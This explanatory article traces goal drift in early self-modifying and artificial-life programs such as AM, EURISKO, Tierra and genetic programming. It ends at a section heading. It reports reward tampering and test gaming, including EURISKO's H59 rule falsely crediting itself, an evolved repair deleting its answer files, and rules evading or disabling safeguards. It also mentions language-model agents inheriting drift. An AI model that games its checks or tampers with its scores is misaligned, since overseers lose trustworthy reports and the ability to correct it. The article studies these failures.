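# Goal drift in early self-modifying programs and artificial life systems

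## What were these programs, and what does it mean for their goals to drift?

From the 1970s to the early 2000s, researchers in artificial intelligence and the younger field of artificial life (the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial media) wrote programs that changed as they ran. A few rewrote their own rules. Others bred new programs over many generations, or copied themselves with errors until the copies no longer matched the original. Many came to do something their authors had not wanted. In a program called EURISKO, for example, one rule got nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something.

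Goal drift is a name for what these cases seem to have in common. Over successive changes to a system, what it actually favours moves away from the *intended goal*, which is whatever its author wanted it to achieve. A system favours the parts it keeps, copies or gives more running time over those it throws away. Most of these systems used a *score*, which is a number or test, to determine which parts to keep, reward or discard. It therefore helps to know where the author wrote down the intended goal and whether the program could access it.

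### Programs that search for concepts and heuristics

*AM*, Douglas Lenat's 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford University, described a program that explored elementary mathematics. AM started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality, and about 250 *heuristics*, which are rules of thumb that suggest what to try or how to judge a result, without a guarantee. One was "if a function is interesting, look at its inverse". Applied to multiplication, it leads to the divisors of a number. Another was to look for the inputs that give a function its most extreme outputs. Applied to divisors, it leads to the numbers with as few divisors as possible, which are the primes. AM did reach the primes. Lenat had given it no list of theorems to find, and its only aim was to keep working on whatever its heuristics rated most interesting.

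AM got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts, largely because it had trouble forming heuristics suited to the new concepts. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat described a successor that treated heuristics as concepts too, so that rules could create, alter and delete other rules. This is *self-modification*, in which a program changes its own rules, code or way of learning while it runs. EURISKO gave each concept and heuristic a rating from 0 to 1000, called its *Worth*. When the program designed fleets for a naval wargame, for example, the Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 as ships that carried them lost simulated battles.

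EURISKO was intended to find useful new concepts and heuristics, and it used a score called Worth as a stand-in for that goal. The program could edit this score because its rules had full access to its code, including the code that assigned Worth. But Lenat also judged the results himself, and the rules could not rewrite his judgment. About every twelve hours of machine time, he went through the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded the ones he understood and liked.

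### Programs bred by a fitness function

In genetic programming, the user writes a *fitness function* instead of writing the program that solves the problem. The fitness function is a procedure that tests each candidate program and scores how well it did, and the system then breeds candidates according to their scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this to horse breeding, where the breeder might keep mating the fastest animals.

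Koza and Poli's *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* works through a run small enough to follow by hand. The task is to find a formula that matches x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1. Fitness is the area between the candidate's curve and the target's, so lower is better and zero is perfect. The run begins with four random formulas: x + 1, x² + 1, the constant 2, and x. The formula x + 1 scores 0.67, x² + 1 scores 1.0, and the other two do worse.

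*Selection* now picks parents, at random but with the odds tilted toward better fitness. Suppose it picks x + 1 and x² + 1. The system stores each program as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. *Crossover* makes a new program by replacing a piece of one parent with a piece of another (square brackets mark the points where the cuts fall):

```
      −                   +                     +
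     / \                 / \                   / \
   [+]  0               ×   1                 ×   1
   / \                 / \                   / \
  x   1              [x]  x                [+]  x


/ \


x   1

first parent        second parent           child
```

The piece x + 1 from the first tree replaces an x in the second. The child is (x + 1) × x + 1, which equals exactly x² + x + 1, so the run stops. *Mutation* replaces a random piece of one program with a new random piece. In the same run, it turns the constant 2 into x ÷ x, which equals 1 and happens to fit better. Koza and Poli designed the example to succeed after one generation. Real runs use thousands or millions of programs, and crossover commonly produces about 90 per cent of each new generation.

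Here the intended goal is in the fitness function, which is outside the programs it scores. The programs ordinarily can't touch it, but they can sometimes interfere with the scoring. Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand stories from people who work with digital evolution, including one about software that evolves repairs for faulty programs. Its fitness function compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of how the researchers had written the test, every candidate then received a perfect score, including many that were plainly broken. Lehman and colleagues chose the most surprising stories from 90 submissions, so the collection doesn't show how often such things happen.

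### Programs that copy themselves

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, built a system called Tierra without an explicit fitness function. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) put a single program of 80 instructions into a block of memory with room for 60,000. All the program did was measure its own length, reserve a free stretch of memory, copy itself there one instruction at a time, and start the copy running. Tierra occasionally flipped a bit during copying, and once the memory was nearly full it began removing programs, mostly old ones and ones that had made many errors. Programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for memory and processor time are *digital organisms*. Those that copy themselves well become common, and Ray (1996), in *Tierra*, says the ability to replicate is the only clearly defined fitness criterion he imposed.

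Ray also hoped the program would produce growing diversity and complexity, as in the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms that he dated to roughly 600 million years ago. He stated this hope in his paper, but no rule in the program rewarded an organism for being new or complicated. His settings still influenced the outcome. One of them fixed how much processor time an organism received for its size, which determined whether selection favoured large or small programs. Parasites, organisms that use a neighbour's copying code, soon appeared. It isn't obvious that they count as drift, since they added to the diversity Ray wanted.

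Avida, which followed Tierra in 1993, partly restored a goal set by the experimenter. Its organisms still compete to copy themselves, but those that perform computations chosen by the experimenter run faster and so leave more copies.

### Four things that go by one name

People use "goal drift" for at least four different things, and a remedy for one may not help with another. A hypothetical program can illustrate the differences. It builds up a collection of rules for forecasting rain and keeps those with the best recorded accuracy.

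*Score tampering* means raising a score by altering how the system records or assigns it, without doing the work that the score is meant to measure. A forecasting rule that writes "100 per cent" into its own accuracy record and forecasts nothing is tampering with its score. EURISKO's credit-taking rule is another example, as is the deletion of the answer files. The deletion raised every candidate's score equally, so the candidate responsible gained no advantage over the others, but it made the score useless for telling good programs from bad.

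A *loophole* is a way to earn a high score that leaves the scoring rules unchanged and satisfies them literally, but misses the intended goal. For example, if all the test days happen to be dry, a rule that always forecasts "no rain" gets full marks, and every number in the records is accurate. Lehman and colleagues report a real case in which the same kind of repair software worked on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and the winning repair made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it had no items to be out of order.

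Whether something is a loophole in this sense depends on what the author wanted, even when the behaviour looks absurd. Under the rules of EURISKO's wargame, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed a ship that needed 99 crew and carried 101, so the first hit left 100 aboard, still enough to run the ship. This is silly as naval engineering, and Lenat called such finds loopholes in the game's rules. But he wanted to win a tournament, and EURISKO's fleets won it in 1981 and 1982, so by that standard the program had not drifted from his goal.

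Some drift is a by-product of *implicit selection*, the survival of whatever persists or copies itself well, whether or not the score measures it. Suppose the forecasting program makes an extra copy of a rule each time another rule calls it. Rules that do little except call one another will multiply, though they forecast no better than the rest. This can happen even when no record has been falsified and the accuracy test is sound, because calls as well as scores affect which rules become common. *Bloat*, the growth of evolved programs without a matching gain in fitness, looks like an example, although it has more than one proposed explanation.

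Last, the criterion itself can change. Suppose the forecasting program revises its own accuracy test so that a forecast counts as good if it arrives quickly. From then on, it keeps fast rules and measures their speed correctly. In the earlier case of the rule that falsified its record, an engineer could detect the problem by wiping the record and running the accuracy test again, because the original test was still in place. Once the program has replaced the test, an engineer can't make that check unless somebody outside kept a copy of the original. This case best deserves to be called goal drift, and it requires a system that can alter the criterion by which it judges its own changes. An ordinary run of genetic programming cannot do this.

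The four overlap, and tampering in particular can have wider effects. When choosing what to run, EURISKO gave priority to rules with a higher Worth, other things being equal. A false score could therefore give a rule more chances to act, and a rule that acts can alter other rules. A bookkeeping fault might thus change what the whole system favours, even though no person or rule rewrote the criterion.

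### Drift without anyone wanting anything

None of these programs represented a goal of its own the way a person does. Someone trying to save money can describe the aim, notice an expensive month and resolve to do better. The evolved formula x² + x + 1 contains no trace of the fitness function used to select it. Ray's first organism contains instructions for copying itself but no representation of copies as a goal. AM and EURISKO come closest, since they kept lists of tasks with reasons attached, but Lenat conceded that AM used its reasons only in "trivial token-like ways". EURISKO generated its credit-taking rule without any intent to deceive, and the rule survived because its Worth went up.

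The word "drift" is still useful because it doesn't require the program to want anything. It describes a gap between the goal the author intended and what the system keeps and discards. That gap can grow while nobody edits the code, and anyone with access to the system can measure it, at least roughly, without settling whether a program has aims. The word can mislead, though. In biology, genetic drift is random change in how common a gene is, whereas many of the changes in these programs had a consistent direction, because whatever spread was earning more credit or making more copies.

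Recent research on language models uses the term more narrowly. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines it as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal specified in its instructions. In these tests, the goal is part of the text the model processes, and the model stays the same throughout while the record of its past actions grows. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) is closer to the older cases. In its experiments, language models ran a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, and recent models held to that goal well under pressure to abandon it. But when they started from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often inherited the drift and failed to correct it.

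## What did AM and EURISKO change in themselves?

AM changed its set of mathematical concepts and very little else. EURISKO could also change the heuristics that proposed and judged its concepts, the format in which it stored them, and parts of its own code. Its ability to change its heuristics matters for goal drift because both programs relied mainly on heuristics to distinguish promising work from junk.

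### How AM chose its work

AM stored each concept as a *frame*, which is a record with named blanks called *slots*. In shortened form, Lenat's example of a frame for the prime numbers looks like this:

```
Name:             Prime numbers
Definition:       numbers with exactly two divisors
Examples:         2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17
Near misses:      0, 1
Generalizations:  numbers; numbers with an even number of divisors
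Conjectures:      unique factorization; Goldbach's conjecture
Worth:            800
```

AM's 115 starting concepts had definitions but few other slots filled in. In each task, AM picked a slot of some concept and tried to fill it in or check its existing contents. This sometimes produced a new concept with blank slots of its own, so the list of possible tasks grew faster than AM could work through it. In a typical run, AM completed about 200 tasks in an hour of processor time, out of thousands it could have tried.

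Most of the skill therefore lay in choosing. AM kept an *agenda*, a list of tasks that its heuristics had proposed, each with one or more reasons attached. Every reason had a rating of up to 1000, and a fixed formula turned the ratings into a priority:

```
priority = R × (0.2 × action + 0.3 × slot + 0.5 × concept)
```

R is the square root of the sum of the squared ratings, divided by 1000 and capped at 1. The other three terms are the values of the kind of action, the kind of slot and the concept involved. For the task "check the examples of primes", with four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, the square root is about 648, so R is 0.648. Lenat had given checking a value of 100 and the examples slot a value of 700, and the Worth of primes was 800, so the part in brackets is 20 + 210 + 400 = 630. The priority is 0.648 × 630, or about 408. AM normally ran the task with the highest priority,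 and the priority also set the task's budget, here about 41 seconds.

The reasons and their ratings came from the heuristics, which were if–then rules that could propose a task, create a concept or fill in a slot. Lenat (1980) reported 243 of them in *The Nature of Heuristics*, slightly fewer than the 250 in the main text of his thesis. He attached each rule to the concept it was about, and AM looked for rules first on the concept it was working on and then on increasingly general ones. Nearly half the rules were attached to one concept, "Any-concept", which covered everything.

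Lenat also tested how much the Worth numbers mattered by setting every starting concept to 200. AM made the same major discoveries in much the same order, though each took about three times as long, and many Worths ended up close to their usual values. When he held every concept, including new ones, at 200 for the whole run, the delays grew and AM kept jumping between unrelated topics. The Worth numbers kept AM on a subject, but its choice of task depended mostly on the specific reasons for each one. In another test, AM counted the reasons for a task and ignored their ratings. It never ran whole classes of useful tasks, because each of those tasks had only one or two good reasons.

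### From sets to primes

AM's initial concepts did not include numbers. Lenat listed the 256 tasks of one run in order, and the steps that led to numbers began at task 41. AM looked for examples of equality and found very few, because two randomly chosen structures are rarely identical. This triggered a heuristic that proposed looking for a looser version of a test if it succeeded occasionally but less than about one time in twenty.

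Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, explains how the loosening worked. AM's procedure for testing whether two sets were equal took an element from the first set, checked that the second set contained it, removed it from both, and repeated until nothing was left. AM produced a version that skipped the check and removed any element from each set. This version returned "true" whenever both sets ran out at the same time, so it tested whether they had the same number of elements.

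By task 44, AM had built a standard collection of identical tokens to represent each size, such as (T T T) for three. The user renamed these collections "numbers". When Lenat deleted equality from AM's starting concepts, AM never reached numbers and instead spent its time on minor facts about kinds of lists and sets.

AM next derived multiplication, at task 57, from an operation on collections. Replacing each token in (T T) with a copy of (T T T) and pooling the copies gives six tokens. AM later reached multiplication in other ways too, and this unexpected agreement raised the concept's Worth. The heuristic about inverses then led AM to invert multiplication, which for 12 gives the collections (12), (2 6), (2 2 3) and (3 4). At task 144, AM combined this inverse operation with a form of union to get the divisors of a number.

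At task 149, the heuristic about extremes made AM define separate concepts for numbers with no divisors, one, two and three. It found no examples of the first and only the number 1 for the second, so it lowered the Worth of both. It also found that the numbers with three divisors, such as 49, were all perfect squares whose square roots had exactly two divisors. AM's heuristics gave great weight to surprising links like this. In a transcript of the same discovery, the link raised the interest rating of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600, and the user told AM to call them primes.

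AM then conjectured that every number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. It also conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture), but printed a warning that this one would be "cute but useless". The warning came from a note that a heuristic had attached to the concept of primes when AM created it. The note marked conjectures that tied primes to multiplication or division as likely to be useful, and Goldbach's conjecture is about addition. The note was a small new rule of judgment, but AM had only filled in the blanks of a template that Lenat had written.

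AM's own procedures for finding square roots, factorizations and divisors were very slow, so the user supplied faster ones.

### Why AM ran down

A full run took AM from 115 concepts to about 300. Of the roughly 200 new ones, Lenat judged about 130 acceptable, meaning that a mathematician might defend studying them. About two dozen of those were significant. He called the other sixty or seventy "real losers", such as the set of even primes, whose only member is 2. Runs ended when memory ran out, but Lenat thought the shortage of suitable heuristics did more to stop AM's progress.

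Lenat attributed AM's decline to its heuristics staying the same while the concepts they judged grew. A new concept began with no heuristics of its own, apart from notes like the one on primes, so AM fell back on those of more general concepts. It ended up deciding what was interesting about numbers with heuristics about objects of any kind, which weren't wrong for numbers but gave little guidance. Lenat called heuristics "compiled hindsight", which suggests that AM couldn't have had the right ones in advance because they come from experience of a subject.

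Lenat later claimed more generally that if a discoverer's heuristics stay fixed, the rate of useful discoveries will gradually fall as the subject changes. His example was planning a trip from San Francisco to Bern. Over a century, travellers had to add many new rules of thumb and revise many old ones, although their goal stayed the same.

By 1983 Lenat had found a second cause. AM made new concepts by editing short pieces of program code, and as it built concepts out of other concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Edits to the longer definitions produced something useful much less often. This complicates the first diagnosis, since even excellent judgment is of limited use when nearly every new concept is bad. Lenat listed new heuristics as one possible remedy, but in hindsight he thought two others were more powerful: a better format for the definitions,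 and a human expert working alongside the program.

AM declined even though neither the program nor anyone else had changed its criteria. Once the material had changed, the same criteria let more rubbish through. AM still moved away from what Lenat wanted, which is a reason to doubt that freezing a program's rules of judgment is enough to keep it doing what its designer wants.

AM also ran into something closer to a loophole. It could make a new operation by *composing* two interesting ones, which means applying one to the result of the other. Composition was itself one of AM's interesting operations, so AM composed it with itself, then did the same with the result. Lenat describes one product that needed five operations as inputs and was almost useless. He stopped most of these loops with a rule against overly regular behaviour. The rule needed care because another of AM's rules gave extra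 priority to tasks that resembled the last one.

### Why heuristics were harder to rewrite than concepts

Lenat built EURISKO to remedy AM's decline. He describes a cycle in which the program gathers examples, looks for patterns, tests conjectures and defines new concepts, much as AM did. It occasionally draws new heuristics from its experience and, more rarely, changes the format in which it stores knowledge. Heuristics guide all of these steps, including those that change heuristics.

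When Lenat applied AM's heuristics to one another, "time after time, the results were terrible," he wrote, and it took him several years to understand why. This had looked easy in 1976 because the heuristics had worked well on mathematical concepts.

AM was written in Lisp, a programming language with deep ties to mathematics, and it defined each concept by a short Lisp test. The test for a "set of sets", for example, checks that something is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout produces a test for a list of lists, which is another sensible concept. AM worked because it was wandering among short Lisp programs, many of which happen to describe worthwhile mathematics. Lenat admitted that, in this light, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke".

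Blind changes were less successful with heuristics, producing results that were almost always useless and often worse than useless. Each heuristic had an If part and a Then part, and many of these parts ran to more than a page of Lisp. Code that long depends on many details fitting together, so a blind change to one of them usually breaks the whole.

Cutting the heuristics into small labelled pieces helped. Lenat looked through the If and Then parts for code that recurred. Many heuristics printed a message as they finished, for instance, so he made a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved those commands into it. Other slots held a quick test of relevance, a slower, more exact one, the conjectures to make, or the new concepts to define. Eventually these slots replaced the single If and Then parts in every heuristic. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old editing operations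 began to produce valid heuristics again.

The labels mattered as well as the length. Code in the slot for defining new concepts had a known purpose and a predictable form, and it ought to take about ten seconds per concept. The program could therefore replace a piece of code with another of the same kind and detect when a piece took far too long. Lenat reports that EURISKO succeeded in changing Lisp functions only when they were divided in this way. He drew this lesson from his experience with the two programs and conceded that using it to explain that experience was circular. Still, it accounts for AM's early success and later decline, and for the failure of the first attempts at EURISKO.

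EURISKO could also extend the format. When it designed computer chips, a slot called Parts came to hold dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. One heuristic was to split any slot that held more than three times the average number of entries, and another was to group the entries by type. EURISKO replaced Parts with separate slots for gates, doped regions (areas of treated semiconductor) and other types of part. On average, it created one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

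### Heuristics that work on heuristics

EURISKO represented heuristics as frames, like its other concepts, so a rule for generalizing an operation could apply to multiplication, to another heuristic or to itself. Lenat deliberately did not separate ordinary rules from rules about rules, but EURISKO then did so itself. It defined a class of rules that could act on other rules, and kept the class because such rules took much longer to run on rules than on ordinary concepts. To test a new heuristic, the program may have to create and test a dozen concepts with it.

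EURISKO gave some concepts two ratings. For these concepts, Worth measured how well the thing itself did its job, and a slot called MyWorth measured how useful the concept's frame had been to EURISKO's research. The Worth of energy guns, for example, fell to 100 because they lost battles. Their MyWorth fell only from 500 to 400, after EURISKO spent some time looking for analogies between them and other weapons and found little.

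EURISKO's ratings could be right even when its explanation for them was wrong. Energy guns lost because ships could carry enough armour to stop them, but EURISKO's explanation was that the guns couldn't hit anything at long range. From this it derived the heuristic that a weapon useless at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat still thought the heuristic was good.

Lenat's fullest example of self-modification involves a heuristic called H12. Another heuristic was to try generalizing any operation that had succeeded many times. H12 had done so, and heuristics counted as operations, so EURISKO added generalizing H12 to its agenda.

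Like other heuristics, H12 had two tests of relevance. A quick test, in a slot called IfPotentiallyRelevant, ruled out clearly irrelevant cases, and a slower one, IfTrulyRelevant, decided whether the heuristic applied. H12's quick test joined its conditions with AND. One of the heuristics working on the task changed the AND to OR, which made a new heuristic, H12′. Suppose the quick test had required an operation with at least ten known examples. After the change, it would accept every operation and anything else with at least ten known examples.

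H12′ passed its quick test much more often than H12 did, but it passed the exact test no more often. The looser quick test also took about as long to run as the old one. The change had brought no benefit, so EURISKO deleted H12′.

EURISKO then wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. These included rules against replacing AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic, generalizing the IfPotentiallyRelevant slot, and changing the main connective in any slot. One failure wasn't enough to tell which rule was the right lesson, and most were bound to be too sweeping, so EURISKO gave each one only some chance of being obeyed and kept detailed records of how it did. The first eventually became permanent, along with a variant of the second.

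Here, self-modification worked roughly as Lenat hoped. EURISKO made a change, measured it, undid it and learned a limited lesson. It could measure the change because the edit altered only the quick test and left the exact test as a standard. If the edit had loosened the exact test, H12′ would have counted as truly relevant more often, and EURISKO would have needed another sign of the problem, such as poor later results. EURISKO also added the lessons to the heuristics that guided later changes, so the episode affected which changes it was likely to try next. It would have added a bad lesson in the same way, and the main protection against that lesson would have been its record.

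### What the mathematics runs produced

Lenat started EURISKO on the same set theory as AM, but he and the computer scientists Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon had condensed most of AM's 243 heuristics into 50 more general ones. EURISKO repeated many of AM's results. It spent about half its time on useful objects and operations, a quarter on "awful concepts", and a quarter on trying to make new heuristics and kinds of slot.

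With number theory added, EURISKO held about 200 mathematical concepts. In about 500 hours of running, it considered another 1,000 and kept 200 as interesting. Eleven of those were valuable new heuristics, and seven were useful new kinds of slot. People later inspected the 200 it kept and agreed that they were interesting. This supports EURISKO's judgment of what it kept, but doesn't show how many of the other 800 were good ideas.

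One of EURISKO's new heuristics would have helped AM. EURISKO found that multiplying numbers was quick, while the inverse, finding all the ways to factor a number, was slow. From this it derived the heuristic that if a program will use an inverse function even once, it is usually worth searching for a fast way to compute it. AM had needed its user to supply a fast procedure for factoring.

Four of the seven new kinds of slot were for heuristics only. Three of these dealt with the common problem of a supposedly new function that gave the same answer every time, returned its input unchanged, or matched the function it came from. The fourth held conjectures. EURISKO also improved its records of which heuristics worked by adding two further slots, which recorded how often each heuristic had tried to make a conjecture and how often the attempt had ended in an error.

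AM's decline had shown the need for new heuristics specific to set theory and number theory, but none of the powerful ones EURISKO found was specific to either field. Lenat suggested that earlier mathematicians had left little for a shallow search to find, or that he had organized the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. EURISKO did better in newer fields. In chip design, where about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, it found a compact three-dimensional device that computed two logical functions at once. Its other success was designing fleets for the wargame tournaments.

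### Editing its own code

EURISKO also held descriptions of 200 common Lisp functions and about half of its own functions, so that it could study and change them. It started with two Lisp equality tests: EQ, which checks whether two names refer to the same object in memory, and EQUAL, which checks whether two structures have the same contents. EURISKO found from examples that whenever EQ returns true, EQUAL does too. Following a heuristic, it then tried to speed up EQUAL by running EQ first. This worked, to Lenat's surprise, and exposed a small fault in that version of Lisp.

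EURISKO next went through its own code, replacing EQUAL with EQ and sometimes the reverse. It was following a general heuristic to use one function in place of another wherever possible if the first could often do the same job with fewer resources. The flaw was in "often", because EQ is faster but gives the wrong answer for two separate lists with the same contents. Lenat reports that a few of the changes were improvements, that most swaps from EQ to EQUAL were useless, and that most swaps in the other direction were "downright bugs". The heuristic favoured speed and didn't require that the program still work. EURISKO later defined a class of functions that were fast but dangerous, which at least gave it a way to describe the problem.

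The same line of research led EURISKO to the concept of an atom, the basic indivisible object in Lisp. Once it could pick out atoms, it could overwrite parts of them and wreck the system it was running on, which Lenat found hard to prevent.

The most ambitious target was the control loop, the procedure that decided what EURISKO did next. At each of three levels (topics, tasks within a topic, and heuristics within a task), the loop selected something, carried it out and reviewed the result. Lenat stored the loop as an ordinary frame so that the program could improve it. This let EURISKO explain what it was doing, notice when a heuristic's quick test ran more slowly than its exact test, and detect when it was in danger of repeating itself forever. But Lenat conceded that changing the loop "has always resulted in bugs", which he blamed on the program's inadequate grasp of programming and of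 how learning works.

EURISKO's successful changes were therefore mostly to small parts that had a known function and could be checked by a test that the change did not alter. But EURISKO could change much more than these parts, as the credit-taking rule, H59, shows.

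## How did some rules earn credit for work they had not done?

H59 was one of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote for itself, and its Worth quickly reached 999 out of a possible 1000. Lenat examined it with some excitement but couldn't see what made it so good. He watched it run and eventually found that whenever a new conjecture got a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

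### How a name became a rating

EURISKO kept detailed records about its own contents. A slot called MyCreator named the person who had typed in a frame or the heuristic that had produced it. After running a heuristic, EURISKO also recorded the time and memory used and any new frames made. Lenat kept these records so that heuristics could look for patterns in them, for example in everything that one new heuristic had tried. But heuristics could also write to the records, because EURISKO stored a list of discoverers in a slot, much as it stored a list of examples of prime numbers.

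H59, a heuristic in EURISKO, added its name to the record of a discovery it had not made. The part of EURISKO that rated heuristics then credited H59 with the discovery and raised its Worth. As a result, H59 probably ran more often and had more chances to add its name to other discoveries. H59 did not need to change its Worth directly. Apart from the false entry, everything worked as intended, so a check of the arithmetic would have found no mistake.

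H59 also added its name only to successes. Lenat gives no formula for turning discoveries into Worth, but suppose a heuristic's Worth were the average Worth of its conjectures. A heuristic that made ten conjectures, two rated 900 and 850 and the other eight rated 200, would average 335. A heuristic that added its name to only the best two would average 875. Under a formula like this, it would outrank every heuristic that did the work, because their averages would include their failures.

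This is a clear case of score tampering. It damaged EURISKO's knowledge of which heuristics worked, and the program existed largely to acquire that knowledge. The conjectures were as good as before, and their real discoverers kept their credit because H59 listed itself alongside them.

Two later accounts differ in the details. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, writes that the rule searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its name in their MyCreator slots. He adds that Lenat became curious because the rule's Worth kept rising. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, describe a rule that listed itself as a creator of other heuristics and say it reached the maximum rating. The accounts disagree about whether the rule put its name on conjectures, concepts or heuristics, and about whether it did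 so at the moment of discovery or afterwards. They agree that it gained its rating by adding its name to a record of who had made what.

### Why a rule could not guard the rules

Lenat found this kind of trick "particularly difficult to prevent". A new heuristic that cut the Worth of any rule that put its name on work it hadn't done would have been vulnerable too, because it would have been a frame like the others. A rule could have loosened the heuristic's test (as happened to H12), lowered its Worth so that it seldom ran, or deleted it. A check in ordinary program code would have been no safer, because the rules could edit that too.

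EURISKO was always trying changes, so it could have disabled the safeguard on Worth scores by chance, without any rule being designed to do so. Most changes to the safeguard would have brought no benefit, but one that disabled it would have let a rule like H59 earn a high Worth again. Because EURISKO favoured rules with a high Worth, this would have helped keep the safeguard off.

Lenat finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify, but he doesn't list what he put in it. To stop H59, this code would have had to control how names got into the record, for instance by checking each name against a log of which heuristic was running at the time. Locking the Worth number alone would not have stopped it, because H59 raised its Worth through a false record and the normal rating procedure.

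### Rules that deleted, looped and cut corners

Another heuristic classed all machine-made heuristics as terrible and instructed EURISKO to eliminate them. Lenat attributes it to a "daring but ill-advised experiment" by EURISKO. The heuristic was itself machine-made, and EURISKO happened to eliminate it among the first, which ended the problem.

Richard Forsyth's retelling, in a 1984 book on expert systems that Ralph Kenyon quotes on his website, is neater than Lenat's account. Forsyth wrote that EURISKO had noticed that human rules tended to be better than its own, and that the first machine-made rule it erased was the one causing the deletions. Lenat doesn't give that reason and says only that the rule was among the first to go, so EURISKO may have lost some good heuristics before it. If EURISKO had held 21 machine-made heuristics, including this one, and deleted them in random order, it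 would on average have lost ten others first.

Unlike H59, this rule gained no credit. It changed the criterion for keeping a heuristic from how well it had performed to who had written it, which is the nearest thing in EURISKO to drift in the criterion itself. The rule deleted itself only because it happened to meet its own condition for deletion. A rule to eliminate every heuristic written by a person would not have deleted itself, and the program might have run all night before Lenat saw the result. Protecting the credit records wouldn't have helped, since deleting heuristics was a normal part of EURISKO's work.

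Johnson describes a third sort of failure, in which a mutant heuristic did little more than trigger itself repeatedly. According to Miller and Drexler, Lenat reported that EURISKO consistently found ways to enter infinite loops during long runs. Such a rule can take over the processor without a high Worth or a false record, because each run triggers the next. Implicit selection is the best label for this, although one rule stuck in a loop is a very simple case. EURISKO's records of normal running times offered some defence.

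The dangerous Lisp substitutions were a different case. Lenat reports that EURISKO replaced EQUAL with EQ and also found that it could use NCONC in place of APPEND. Both NCONC and APPEND join two lists. APPEND copies the first list and attaches the second to the copy, whereas NCONC saves time by attaching the second directly to the first. If the lists are (1 2) and (3 4), both functions return (1 2 3 4), but NCONC also changes the first list to (1 2 3 4). Any other part of the program that relies on the original (1 2) then gets the wrong list.

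This was a loophole. The heuristic behind both substitutions favoured functions that used fewer computing resources, and NCONC did use fewer. The measurements were accurate but left out the side effects. EURISKO also overwrote parts of Lisp's atoms and wrecked the system it was running on, but it gained nothing by any measure from doing so. That was an ordinary bug with unusually large consequences, and calling it goal drift would stretch the term.

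### Would protected code have been enough?

Mark Miller, then at Xerox PARC, and Eric Drexler, then at MIT, thought Lenat's remedy gave up too much. They treated EURISKO as an ecosystem of competing heuristics, and called rules parasites if they used resources and returned nothing of value. They argued that a protected layer could stop parasites only if it contained everything that assigned ratings. But then a major part of the system couldn't improve, which would defeat much of the purpose of moving from AM to EURISKO.

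They also argue that a ban on self-reward would leave room for what they call "kickbacks". One heuristic, the judge, might regularly give another a high rating. A variant of the second heuristic that happens to raise the judge's own rating will do better than its rivals, because a judge with a higher rating runs more often and gives out more high ratings. The way the judge assigns ratings doesn't change, and neither heuristic rewards itself, so a safeguard that looked for rules crediting themselves would miss this.

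On this view, the root problem was that EURISKO's heuristics could create value from nothing. Suppose two useless heuristics start with a Worth of 500, and each adds 50 to the other's Worth every time it runs. After ten rounds, both have the maximum of 1000. Miller and Drexler propose replacing such ratings with a currency that heuristics can pass on but cannot create. If the two heuristics then pay each other 50 units each round, they still have 500 each, however long they continue. If each must also pay 5 units a round for processor time, both are bankrupt after 100 rounds.

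New money would come only from outside users, either people or other programs, who would pay for finished results and leave the heuristics to develop their own ways of evaluating the steps in between. The proposal still needs protected code to stop heuristics from forging currency, but that code would not rate heuristics as good or bad. Miller and Drexler present many of their points as hypotheses to test. They concede that a productive heuristic might support an unproductive one without detecting it, but they expect competition to eliminate most such cases.

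### Holland's bucket brigade

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had already developed a scheme with many of these features. His *classifier systems* are collections of simple rules, called classifiers. Each rule has a condition and an action. The condition is a string of 0s, 1s and # signs, where # matches either digit. The condition 1#0 matches both 100 and 110, so a rule with more # signs is more general. A rule's action can be a move in the outside world or a message that triggers other rules.

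Each rule has a *strength*. When several rules match the current situation, they bid in proportion to their strength, and higher bids are more likely to win. A genetic algorithm also uses strength as fitness, breeding new rules from strong ones and discarding weak ones. A fixed procedure updates the strengths, and the rules cannot alter either the numbers or the procedure, so H59's trick is impossible here.

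The harder problem is *credit assignment*, deciding which of many parts deserve reward for a success. Suppose a simulated animal must press a lever, walk through the door it opens, and eat the food behind it. Only eating brings a reward, but strengthening the eating rule alone would be useless, because the animal would never reach the food without the rules for pressing the lever and walking through the door.

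Holland's answer was the *bucket brigade*, named after a line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. A rule that wins the right to act pays its bid to the rule that set up its opportunity. The walking rule pays the lever rule, and the eating rule pays the walking rule. The lever rule acts first, so its payment leaves the system. Suppose all three start with a strength of 100, each bids 20 per cent of its strength, and the food is worth 70:

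| | Lever rule | Walking rule | Eating rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After run 1 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| After run 2 | 100 | 110 | 190 |
| After run 3 | 102 | 126 | 222 |
| In the long run | 350 | 350 | 350 |

In the first run, each rule pays 20. The lever and walking rules get 20 back, while the eating rule gets 70 and rises to 150. In the second run, the eating rule therefore bids 30, and the walking rule gains 10. In the third, the walking rule bids 22, so the lever rule gains 2. The strengths stop changing at 350, where each rule pays 20 per cent of its strength, or 70, and receives the same amount. The reward moves back one rule at a time through payments between neighbouring rules, so no part of the system has to work out that pressing the lever led to the food.

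### Free riders

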